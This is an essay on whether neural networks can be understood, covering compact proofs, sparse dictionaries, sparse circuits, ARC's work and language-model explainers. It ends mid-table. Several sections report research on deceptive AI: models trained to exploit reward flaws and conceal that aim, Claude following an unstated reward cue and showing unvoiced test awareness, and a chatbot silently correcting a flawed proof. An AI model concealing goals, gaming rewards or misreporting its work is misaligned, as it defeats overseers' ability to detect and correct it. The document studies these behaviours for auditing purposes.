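Physicists can predict a lot about a gas from its temperature and pressure, without knowing the position and speed of every atom. A few such quantities might also describe a network, but Lillicrap and Kording argue that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of everything the animal has learned. They see trained networks in much the same way. They accept that a rough description may be useful for some purposes, such as predicting eye movements, but doubt that it could ever perform a task that depends on a complicated world.

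Recent work on untrained networks fits their answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has developed ways to calculate a network's average output from its weights instead of sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the calculation sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. These networks had random weights, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) also makes its claims about untrained networks. The neurons of an untrained network are statistically interchangeable, like the atoms of a gas, and training makes them different from one another.

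A rough description might still be useful. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex AI agent is generally to run it in its environment, and that studying its internal details therefore won't yield reliable forecasts. But it also accepts that coarse models could make reliable predictions in unfamiliar situations, within a limited scope. Temperature and pressure are also limited in scope, since they can't be used to locate a particular atom.

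Another reply is that the procedures for using facts may be short even though the facts themselves are incompressible. Suppose a network has memorised which of three sports each of 1,000 athletes plays, where the sports are equally common and follow no pattern. Each athlete's sport takes log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits, so no description of the whole list can be much shorter than 1,600 bits. But the procedure is just to find the name and read off the sport. People understand phone books in this way without knowing any of the numbers in them.

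Lillicrap and Kording divide a network into a short recipe and a large body of data. This reply requires a similar division after training. A programmer would keep a phone book and the procedure for searching it in separate files, but training doesn't separate facts from procedures, and the same weights can store facts and process them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into this problem when they tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sports people play. They later wrote a post about how memorisation differs from other learning and how this limits the possible explanations.

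It is also unclear what counts as a fact. "Michael Jordan plays basketball" is a fact, and carrying a digit in addition is part of a procedure. But recognising a cat from behind in poor light may depend on thousands of small regularities in how fur, ears and shadows look, which could count as either. If most of a network's ability is like this, moving the facts into a separate file won't leave a short procedure behind.

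Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is a conjecture nearly opposite to Lillicrap and Kording's. It holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks use to generalise, meaning to handle new inputs. They reason that a network can generalise only if it has learned regularities in its training data, and that a regularity is by definition something that allows a shorter description. A network trained on random labels can memorise them but can't generalise, because the labels contain no regularities to learn.

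The principle seems right about compressibility, and it answers the argument about balloons because it doesn't cover memorised facts. But a regularity can be compressible without being simple enough for people to understand, as the Sheffer stroke and AlphaZero's recipe both show. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as an assumption mechanistic interpretability needs in order to succeed, which isn't evidence that it is true. Several groups have tried to find or create short descriptions of actual networks, and their results are better evidence.

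### Proofs that a small network works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use mathematical proofs to measure how much an explanation of a network captures. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 weights.

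The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 51 gets 3.4 times as much as 50. On average, the networks give the right answer for 99.92% of inputs. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some figure, with as little calculation as possible. They wrote 102 proof strategies, which differ in how much they use of this account of the mechanism:

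| Proof | Calculations (approx.) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof in the top row requires no understanding. The next one relies on the network's structure. Suppose the last of the four numbers is 30 and the largest is 50. If the network is right on all inputs made of 50, 30 and one other number from the list, it is also right on the original. The two shortest proofs rely on the way attention grows with a number's size, which makes it possible to check many small numbers together.

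The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose two parts of a network add −10 and +10 to a score on one kind of input, and nothing on another kind. The true total is always 0. Someone who knows only the range of each part has to combine the worst case of one (−10) with the worst case of the other (0), and can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. The trick in the table uses knowledge of how the parts vary to make such estimates less pessimistic, and it doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

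The quality of the explanation also matters at a fixed length. Some of the shorter proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, and their guarantees tended to be stronger where this was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, therefore recommends compact proofs for scoring the accuracy and simplicity of explanations together.

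Attention in these networks depends on several matrices multiplied together. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix with a simplified version, the individual errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short, humanly readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, part of the reason a large network works may have no short description, even if its main algorithm does.

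A short proof explains a network without giving a person an understanding of it. Even the shortest useful proofs take about 250 calculations per weight, which a computer carries out and nobody reads. A person can read the argument that these calculations give a valid guarantee, and can learn from which shortcuts work. But Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

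### Counting the bits in a dictionary

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measure the length of a dictionary's descriptions directly. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who already has the dictionary. For each token, the sender has to say which features are active and how strongly. If $k$ features are active out of a dictionary of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the message needs at most about

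$$k\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. For one layer of GPT-2, they take a dictionary of 25,000 features with 65 active at a time and 7 bits per strength. That gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. They calculate a description length of 13,993 bits, which looks like a mistake. Picking out one text takes about 1,999 bits, and their formula adds 7 for a total of 2,006, but 13,993 is 1,999 multiplied by 7. The ordinary dictionary still needs fewer bits than the corrected figure, though the difference is much smaller. As they say, the comparison also favors the ordinary dictionary because it reproduces only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two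 methods reproduce all of it.

Sparse autoencoders are normally trained to have few active features, which pushes them towards very large dictionaries of very specific features. Scoring them by description length in bits penalises large dictionaries, because identifying one feature among many takes more bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this scoring on images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. The largest dictionaries had features that looked like whole digits, and the smallest had fragments or blurs. The dictionary with the shortest descriptions had features that looked like pen strokes, which can form part of several digits.

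By the same count, feature splitting is worthwhile when it shortens the description. Suppose two properties, A and B, are independent and each present half the time. A dictionary can have one feature for each property, or split them into three features: only A, only B, and both. Splitting reduces the average number of active features from 1 to 0.75, so a method that rewards sparsity will do it, but it lengthens the description from 2 bits to about 2.4. If each property is still present half the time but the two occur together 45% of the time, splitting shortens the description to about 1.6 bits.

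Ayonrinde and colleagues require a code to have *independent additivity* as well as being short, because a short code can be unreadable to a person, as a zip file is. Independent additivity means that someone can explain several features together by explaining each one and adding up the results. An ordinary sparse autoencoder meets this condition when it reconstructs a layer's activations, because it adds the features together. But the features can still interact in later layers, which aren't additive.

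The count also leaves out the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore its length because the sender transmits it only once. The dictionary for GPT-2 has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number, and the shorter messages save that many bits after roughly 34,000 tokens. A computer processes that much text quickly. For a person, the dictionary is the hard part, because they have to learn what the features mean before they can understand the short messages.

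### Networks trained to have short circuits

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to describe from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero, so each neuron is connected to just a few others.

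They then tested the networks on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activity. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, *dense* networks that were equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

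Gao and colleagues' circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The researchers removed some nodes with negligible effect by hand, but their diagram shows everything the network needs to do the task almost perfectly, and it contains no error nodes.

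A second circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Someone who understands this can predict a weakness. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the network should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. Gao and colleagues tested the full network on long lists, and it made this mistake. They also got it to close a simple list with two brackets by putting an extra opening bracket in a comment before the list. They had no control group, but it seems unlikely that someone who knew only the network's behavior would have thought of either test. Dense networks of similar ability had the same weakness.

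These are some of the clearest explanations of any language model's behaviour, but they came at a high price:

- Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones of the same ability, both to train and to run.
- With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the network worse at predicting code. Larger networks do better on both counts, but Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.
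- The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, they could only partly separate the concepts.

The parts of a circuit also have connections outside it. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, of which the task uses 9. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their account have another 1,217. They think the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

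A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines individual weights without starting from a task. It finds that people can understand a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks, far more than in dense ones. Since the zeros need no explanation, the zeros and the understood weights together make up a large share of each sparse network. But one weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so explaining each weight separately does not by itself explain what they do together.

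None of this directly describes the dense networks that people use. To connect sparse networks to dense ones, Gao and colleagues trained one of each together, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to output the other type. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

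Lillicrap and Kording could accept nearly all of this. Closing a quotation mark is closer in complexity to tic-tac-toe than to Go, and the loss of ability in sparser networks fits their claim that compressed systems do worse at complicated tasks. Gao and colleagues have shown that training can affect whether a simple skill has a short description, since dense networks need much larger circuits for the same 20 tasks.

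### Tiny networks that nobody can explain

ARC has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a test for anyone who hopes to understand large networks completely. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these networks that ARC describes reads two numbers and has two neurons and ten parameters. ARC used its analysis of the network to write a cleaner version by hand. After this version reads both numbers, one neuron holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't, and the other neuron does the same for the first over the second. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so the network identifies the first number as smaller. The handmade network is always right, and the trained one is wrong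 about once in 13,000 inputs, an error rate ARC could derive from the weights. This description meets Lillicrap and Kording's test for usefulness, which is that a programmer could build the network from it without training.

ARC also has a stricter standard, *surprise accounting*. ARC adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts in the explanation are and how surprising the network's accuracy remains once they are known. For this network, ARC checked the signs and sizes of some weights (14 bits), compared four pairs of coefficients (4 bits), and found that two further pairs matched to within one part in 2,048 (22 bits). ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits that training needed to select it. The total here is about 40 bits, which is plausibly within that limit.

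The results get worse quickly as the networks grow:

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | 100% | Understood |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less understood |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | Not understood |

In the largest of the three networks, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. Each tracks a maximum, in some cases the maximum of all the numbers so far except one. This gave ARC an idea for how to solve the task, which it used to build a better network by hand with 22 neurons. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to anything in the handmade network. People who took up the problem online have described more of the trained network's behaviour, though one of them called the result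 far from a complete explanation.

ARC would accept less than full understanding. It has challenged researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as they could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. For most of the larger networks in the collection, ARC would regard even this as a major breakthrough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress of this kind on trained two-layer networks.

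Neither of Lillicrap and Kording's reasons seems to apply to this failure. Finding the second-largest number requires no knowledge of the world, and the task can be described in a sentence. The network is also small. Stored as 32-bit numbers, its 432 parameters take up fewer than 14,000 bits, which a person could get through in about eight minutes at the speed of reading English. Training found a solution that works fairly well but isn't tidy, just as the transformer in Casper's challenge never learned the function behind its labels. A network can therefore lack a known short description even when its task has one.

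Large networks may still be understandable. ARC's standard is much stricter than being able to answer some what-if questions, and by that looser standard people already understand part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. The 16 neurons also have to do everything at once, while a large network may have room to keep some skills separate. ARC concludes only that, because language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand these networks.

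Success with small networks is just as hard to extrapolate. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if their method scales well, and they acknowledge that such models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They suggest training a bridged sparse network on a single important kind of behaviour, such as refusal or deception, which might have a short description even if the whole network doesn't.

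## Understanding shared among people or left to machines

A network with no short description may be too much for any one person to understand. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner or an operating system either, but it would be odd to say that nobody understands them. Perhaps a group of people could share an understanding of a network in the same way. Or perhaps people could leave the explanation to machines, which can process far more than any group can.

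### What a group can understand

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how long certain particles last before they decay. The experiment took more work than one physicist could do in a lifetime, and more kinds of expertise than any one author had. According to Hardwig, either each author knew the result while relying on evidence that only colleagues had, or the group knew it and no member did.

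Hardwig was writing about knowledge, and understanding is harder to get from someone else. A physicist can know a particle's lifetime because a colleague told her, but that doesn't let her see why it has that value. For much the same reason, Strevens holds that grasp can't depend on other people's help.

Kenneth Boyd's article *Group Understanding* contrasts two accounts. On the deflationary account, a group understands something only if most or all of its members do, so dividing a network among many readers would not give the group an understanding of it. On the inflationary account, a group's understanding can go beyond that of its members. Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) gives what may be the best example, a navy crew working out its ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship read the bearings of landmarks, another sailor writes them down, and a plotter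 draws the lines on a chart to see where they cross. The team can find the ship's position although each sailor performs only one step. If understanding is judged by performance, as Ylikoski judges it, the team arguably understands where the ship is and how that depends on the bearings.

The sailors combine their results every few minutes. If 250 people divide up a dictionary and only save their notes in a shared folder, the folder is another explanation that nobody understands. The group understands the network only if its members can combine their parts to answer a question that needs several of them. Researchers could test this with the usual prediction tasks, letting the readers consult each other and comparing them with an equally large team that has no explanation.

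### Why engineers can divide the work

The people who design an airliner's wing need to know the engine's weight, its thrust and the forces where it is attached, but not how its fuel burns. This is enough because engineers agree on these quantities before anyone builds the parts, then test each part against the agreement, and then test the parts together.

Dividing the understanding of a system among teams sometimes fails. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds and another team's software treated the figures as newton-seconds, which made them wrong by a factor of about 4.4. Investigators could tell which team had made the mistake because a written specification required metric units.

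A trained network has no such specification. Researchers design some of its boundaries, such as the layers and the size of the residual stream, but these fix only how many numbers pass from one part to the next. Training determines what those numbers represent, and nobody writes that down. If a feature labelled "US cities" doesn't respond to New York, it hasn't violated a specification, because the label is only somebody's guess about what the feature does.

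A network's parts are also harder to test separately. An engineer can run an engine on a stand, but when researchers suppress one part of a network, other parts may compensate. The parts have many connections that a given task doesn't use, even in the sparse networks that Gao and colleagues trained to be easy to read.

A company's staff can divide up the training recipe, since people designed it in pieces. One team understands the data, another the architecture and another the hardware. Together, they probably understand how a large language model was made. People could also divide up the parts of the trained model that happen to be nearly independent, such as the two addition paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but researchers have to discover which parts those are.

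### Turning activity into text

A language model can take over some of the reading by writing descriptions for people, as it does when it labels features, or by answering a person's questions about a network. A program can also check an explanation that no person reads, and only this last arrangement does without human understanding entirely.

The most developed descriptions come from a method that does not use the dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes language models trained in pairs. One model, the *verbalizer*, receives the activation at a single token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the *reconstructor*, tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match. A perfect reconstruction scores 1,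 and one no better than always guessing the average activation scores 0. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer wrote garbled text while the score went up. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

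They also checked whether the verbalizer's wording contained a hidden code. If it did, rewriting the text should ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the information seems to be in the text's meaning.

The content of the descriptions is less reliable. When the input was a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. It made false claims like this at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same during training even as the reconstructions improved. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that each sentence is true. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look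 for repeated themes in the descriptions rather than relying on single statements.

A description of what a network does with its input can't be checked against the input, so the researchers edited the verbalizer's description and observed the network. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a note in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's text did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, turned both versions into activations with the reconstructor, and added the difference to Opus's own activation. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the text described something Opus was using. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through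 the public version of the model.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and before any obvious cue in the question. This made the researchers suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers, and they later found such examples.

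It is harder to verify whether a network suspects it is being tested, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of it at 50 tokens in each response. They found some in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. On 10 of 16 actual tests, the rate of such signs was above 5%, and on seven of those Opus never voiced any suspicion. The rate also tended to fall when the researchers made the test questions more realistic. They conclude that the rate rises and falls with Opus's suspicion, but not that a rate of 20% means Opus suspects a test 20% of the time.

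Replacing numbers with text doesn't remove the limits on human attention. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation produces five million tokens, or nearly four million words. One person reading at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute would need about 260 hours to read them all. In practice, people read a sample or have another language model search and summarise the descriptions.

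### Asking the network questions

A reader who doesn't understand a summary can ask about it if the summariser can hold a conversation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes aiming for this kind of conversation. In *agentic interpretability*, a language model helps a person understand the model itself over several turns, keeping track of what that person knows and is confused about. For example, it might give a chess player puzzles slightly too hard for him and use his mistakes to choose the next one.

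This proposal still requires a person to understand the model, but changes how they reach that understanding. Kim and colleagues suggest testing it by having the person predict, after the conversation, how the model will judge new examples.

Kim and colleagues mostly describe what such a method would look like. They acknowledge that a conversation may leave out important behaviour and that a deceptive model could use it to mislead, so they recommend other methods where the stakes are high. They also say that models often can't accurately report why they behave as they do. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation depends on the questions a person asks, so two researchers may get different explanations and neither can easily reproduce the other's. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a report at the end of the conversation that other people can check.

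When GPT-4 explained its own answers, people became more confident but hardly more accurate. One remedy is to base explanations on something other than the model's own account. In *KnowThyself*, Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025) built a chat assistant that passes a user's question to existing interpretability tools and explains the results. *Activation Oracles* (2025) goes further by training a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them, such as what language the text is in.

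It is hard to tell whether such an oracle is reading the network's activity in the intended sense. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could work out the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. Suppose an oracle reports that a network represents a user as a doctor. If the user had mentioned her patients, the oracle might have inferred her job from that remark, whether or not the network had.

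A question can also hint at its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by ten percentage points. When they asked why a model had given a certain answer about electronic locks, one oracle produced a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They trust an unprompted description more. If it mentions Russian when nobody else has, the word is unlikely to be there just because it would be a plausible answer.

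### Explanations that only a program reads

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes using a mathematical explanation of a network, instead of one in natural language, to verify that the network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. One program would find the explanation and another would use it, and no person would need to follow either step.

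The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats finding explanations that people need not be able to read as a modest goal. It argues that if even these are impossible to find, interpretability in general faces a serious obstacle, since explanations that people can read are presumably harder to find. And once there is a formal definition of an explanation, finding one becomes a well-posed search problem that computers can work on.

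The explanations ARC wants are looser than proofs. Suppose two parts of a network each malfunction on one input in 1,000, and the result is dangerous only if both malfunction on the same input. Someone who knows only these two rates can prove only that this happens on at most one input in 1,000, because the two malfunctions might always coincide. A *heuristic* explanation treats them as independent until there is a reason not to, which gives an estimate of one in a million. If someone later finds that the same unusual word triggers both, the estimate goes up. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues were weakened because they had to assume the worst about everything they left out. A heuristic explanation doesn't have to do this, but its estimate can be wrong.

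Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* lists estimating the probability of rare failures as one of two uses for such explanations. If a network fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, testing it on a million random inputs has only about a one in a thousand chance of revealing the failure. An explanation might show how the failure could happen.

The other use is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Filan (2023) discussed in an interview with Mark Xu of ARC. Suppose a network predicts what a security camera will show. On trusted inputs, it predicts a smiling face because it represents a person standing in front of the camera. On a new input, it predicts the same face because it represents somebody tampering with the camera. A program that has an explanation of the trusted cases could detect that this explanation doesn't account for the new one, and raise an alarm. Nobody would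 have to know what either mechanism was or define tampering in advance.

Such an alarm shows only that something is unusual. A harmless input of a new type could also set it off by using an unfamiliar mechanism, and too many false alarms would make the system useless. It is also unclear whether anyone can find such explanations for large networks. ARC's published successes are mostly with random or very small networks, and its new executive director calls the plan "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

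### Proofs nobody can survey

Mathematicians have longer experience with correct arguments that nobody has followed. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which took a computer more than 1,000 hours to check.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what a proof is. Mathematicians had expected proofs to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person could go through the whole argument and see that it holds. Nobody had checked the computer's part this way, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that the machine had worked properly. Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check a proof,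 not part of what makes it a proof.

Checking by people also has limits. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the journal's referees couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check the proof. By 2005, Georges Gonthier had produced a version of the four-colour proof in which a computer checked every logical step. These projects removed most reasonable doubt about the results but didn't make the proofs any easier for people to survey.

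In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston wrote that the unease about the four-colour proof came mainly from a desire to understand why the theorem is true, rather than from doubt that it is. He saw the purpose of mathematics as advancing human understanding, a view he had learned partly from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, in papers that few others could follow. The theorems were correct, but other mathematicians then left the field, leaving fewer people working to understand it.

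Many mathematicians have the same worry about the proofs that OpenAI released in 2026. In September the company published a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans", though he expected it to be useful after serious rewriting.

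On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts about 372 groups of results. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 127 of the solved problems came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives a higher share for the main results, about 42%. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. So machine checking is valuable, because it lets a person who can't follow a hundred pages know that the theorem holds, provided that its Lean statement means what she thinks it means.

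A Lean proof that passes the check may reveal less about the written proof than a reader expects. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to translate a mistaken proof into Lean. The theorem, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, is true because the expression equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The proof they supplied instead used $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is negative at $x = 0$. The chatbot corrected the factors without mentioning the change and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that the code had passed the check might conclude that the original argument was sound.

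They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes release. At one step, the written proof bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the closest Lean theorem needs five more and uses a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code doesn't show that the written proof is right, but they don't claim the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

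The same gap could exist between a formal explanation of a network and an English account of it. If ARC succeeded, a program might establish that a network almost never reveals a password, and a language model might then write a paragraph explaining why. The check would cover the formal explanation but not the paragraph. The reader would be like Strevens's student who takes it on authority that Newton's laws entail Kepler's, though her authority would be much better than most. She would know that the password is safe. To understand why, she would also need to be able to say, for instance, which change to the network would make it unsafe, and the check wouldn't enable her to do that.

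### Trusting the machine that reads

People who use one network to describe another seem to end up relying on two networks they don't understand. A third network could examine the second, but people would then have to trust the third.

The regress, in which people rely on one model to understand another, already occurs in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. A verbalizer described the model's internal activity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model using those descriptions, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the investigator's reports. People had graded 22 reports by hand to calibrate the grader. The descriptions let the investigator discover the hidden motive without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made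 possible.

This test is still informative, because the researchers knew the right answer. People can find out whether an instrument is reliable without understanding how it works. They trust interpreters without understanding their brains, and Hardwig's physicists trusted colleagues whose work they couldn't repeat. In each case, they need evidence that the source is usually right about that kind of thing. But the answers people can check may not be the ones they care about. The false claims that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted were all about the input text, and the verbalizer could be better or worse at describing a network's reasoning than at describing the text.

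Spot checks give good evidence about common errors. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen statements and finds none false, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the statements are false. But if one statement in 10,000 conceals something dangerous, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of including such a statement. Checking statements also can't reveal what the summariser left out. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a verbalizer on a later layer of the same Haiku model, its descriptions included some of the model's odd preferences but not the motive behind them.

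Several summarisers would help if they had different weaknesses. If two summarisers each miss 10% of the important facts and their errors are unrelated, they miss only 1% in common, but if they have the same blind spots, they miss the same 10%. Language models trained on similar text may well have similar blind spots, and a verbalizer starts as a copy of the network it describes. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, and compares oracles that differ only in which version of a model supplied their training activations. Comparing a summariser with a different kind of method is safer. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the answer to a sum although its calculator, which the researchers had rigged, returned 492. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph showed the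 same.

The best evidence comes from predictions that don't depend on any summariser's judgement. If a network is described as giving even numbers because of a reward, then turning the reward into a penalty should change the numbers, and anyone can count them. A person who uses the summaries to make such predictions, and is right more often than someone without them, has also shown that she understands something about the network herself. This works only for statements with observable consequences. It would be very hard to test a claim that a network would deceive its developers if it were certain that nobody was watching, because the network would have to be certain that it wasn't being tested.

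Formal explanations can escape the regress more completely. It doesn't matter how opaque a search program is if a simple program checks what it finds, and the part of Lean that checks proofs is small enough for experts to read and rewrite independently. The checker still needs an exact statement to check. Mathematicians can write one for the four-colour theorem, and perhaps ARC can for the probability that a network outputs a given password, but nobody has written one for "this network is honest with its users".

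## Understanding enough for one decision

Most people who examine a network have a narrower question than whether it is honest with its users. A developer may want to know whether a model is pursuing a hidden aim, and a programmer may want to know why it made a particular mistake. Barez and colleagues use the term *interpretability gap* for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. On a narrow view, this gap matters only when it stops someone from answering their question. A programmer who can explain the mistake well enough to prevent it understands enough, even if she knows nothing about the rest of the network.

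### Finding what someone has hidden

Researchers can test this kind of understanding by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal this aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. But four teams are too few to measure how much a dictionary of features helps beyond reading data and outputs, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer.

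Sheshadri and colleagues therefore ran a much larger test, with an AI agent in place of the teams. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, for example, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to each model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right:

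| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text from many openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message in many such conversations | 53.2% |
| The model continues replies whose first words the helper chose | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester with preset scenarios | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

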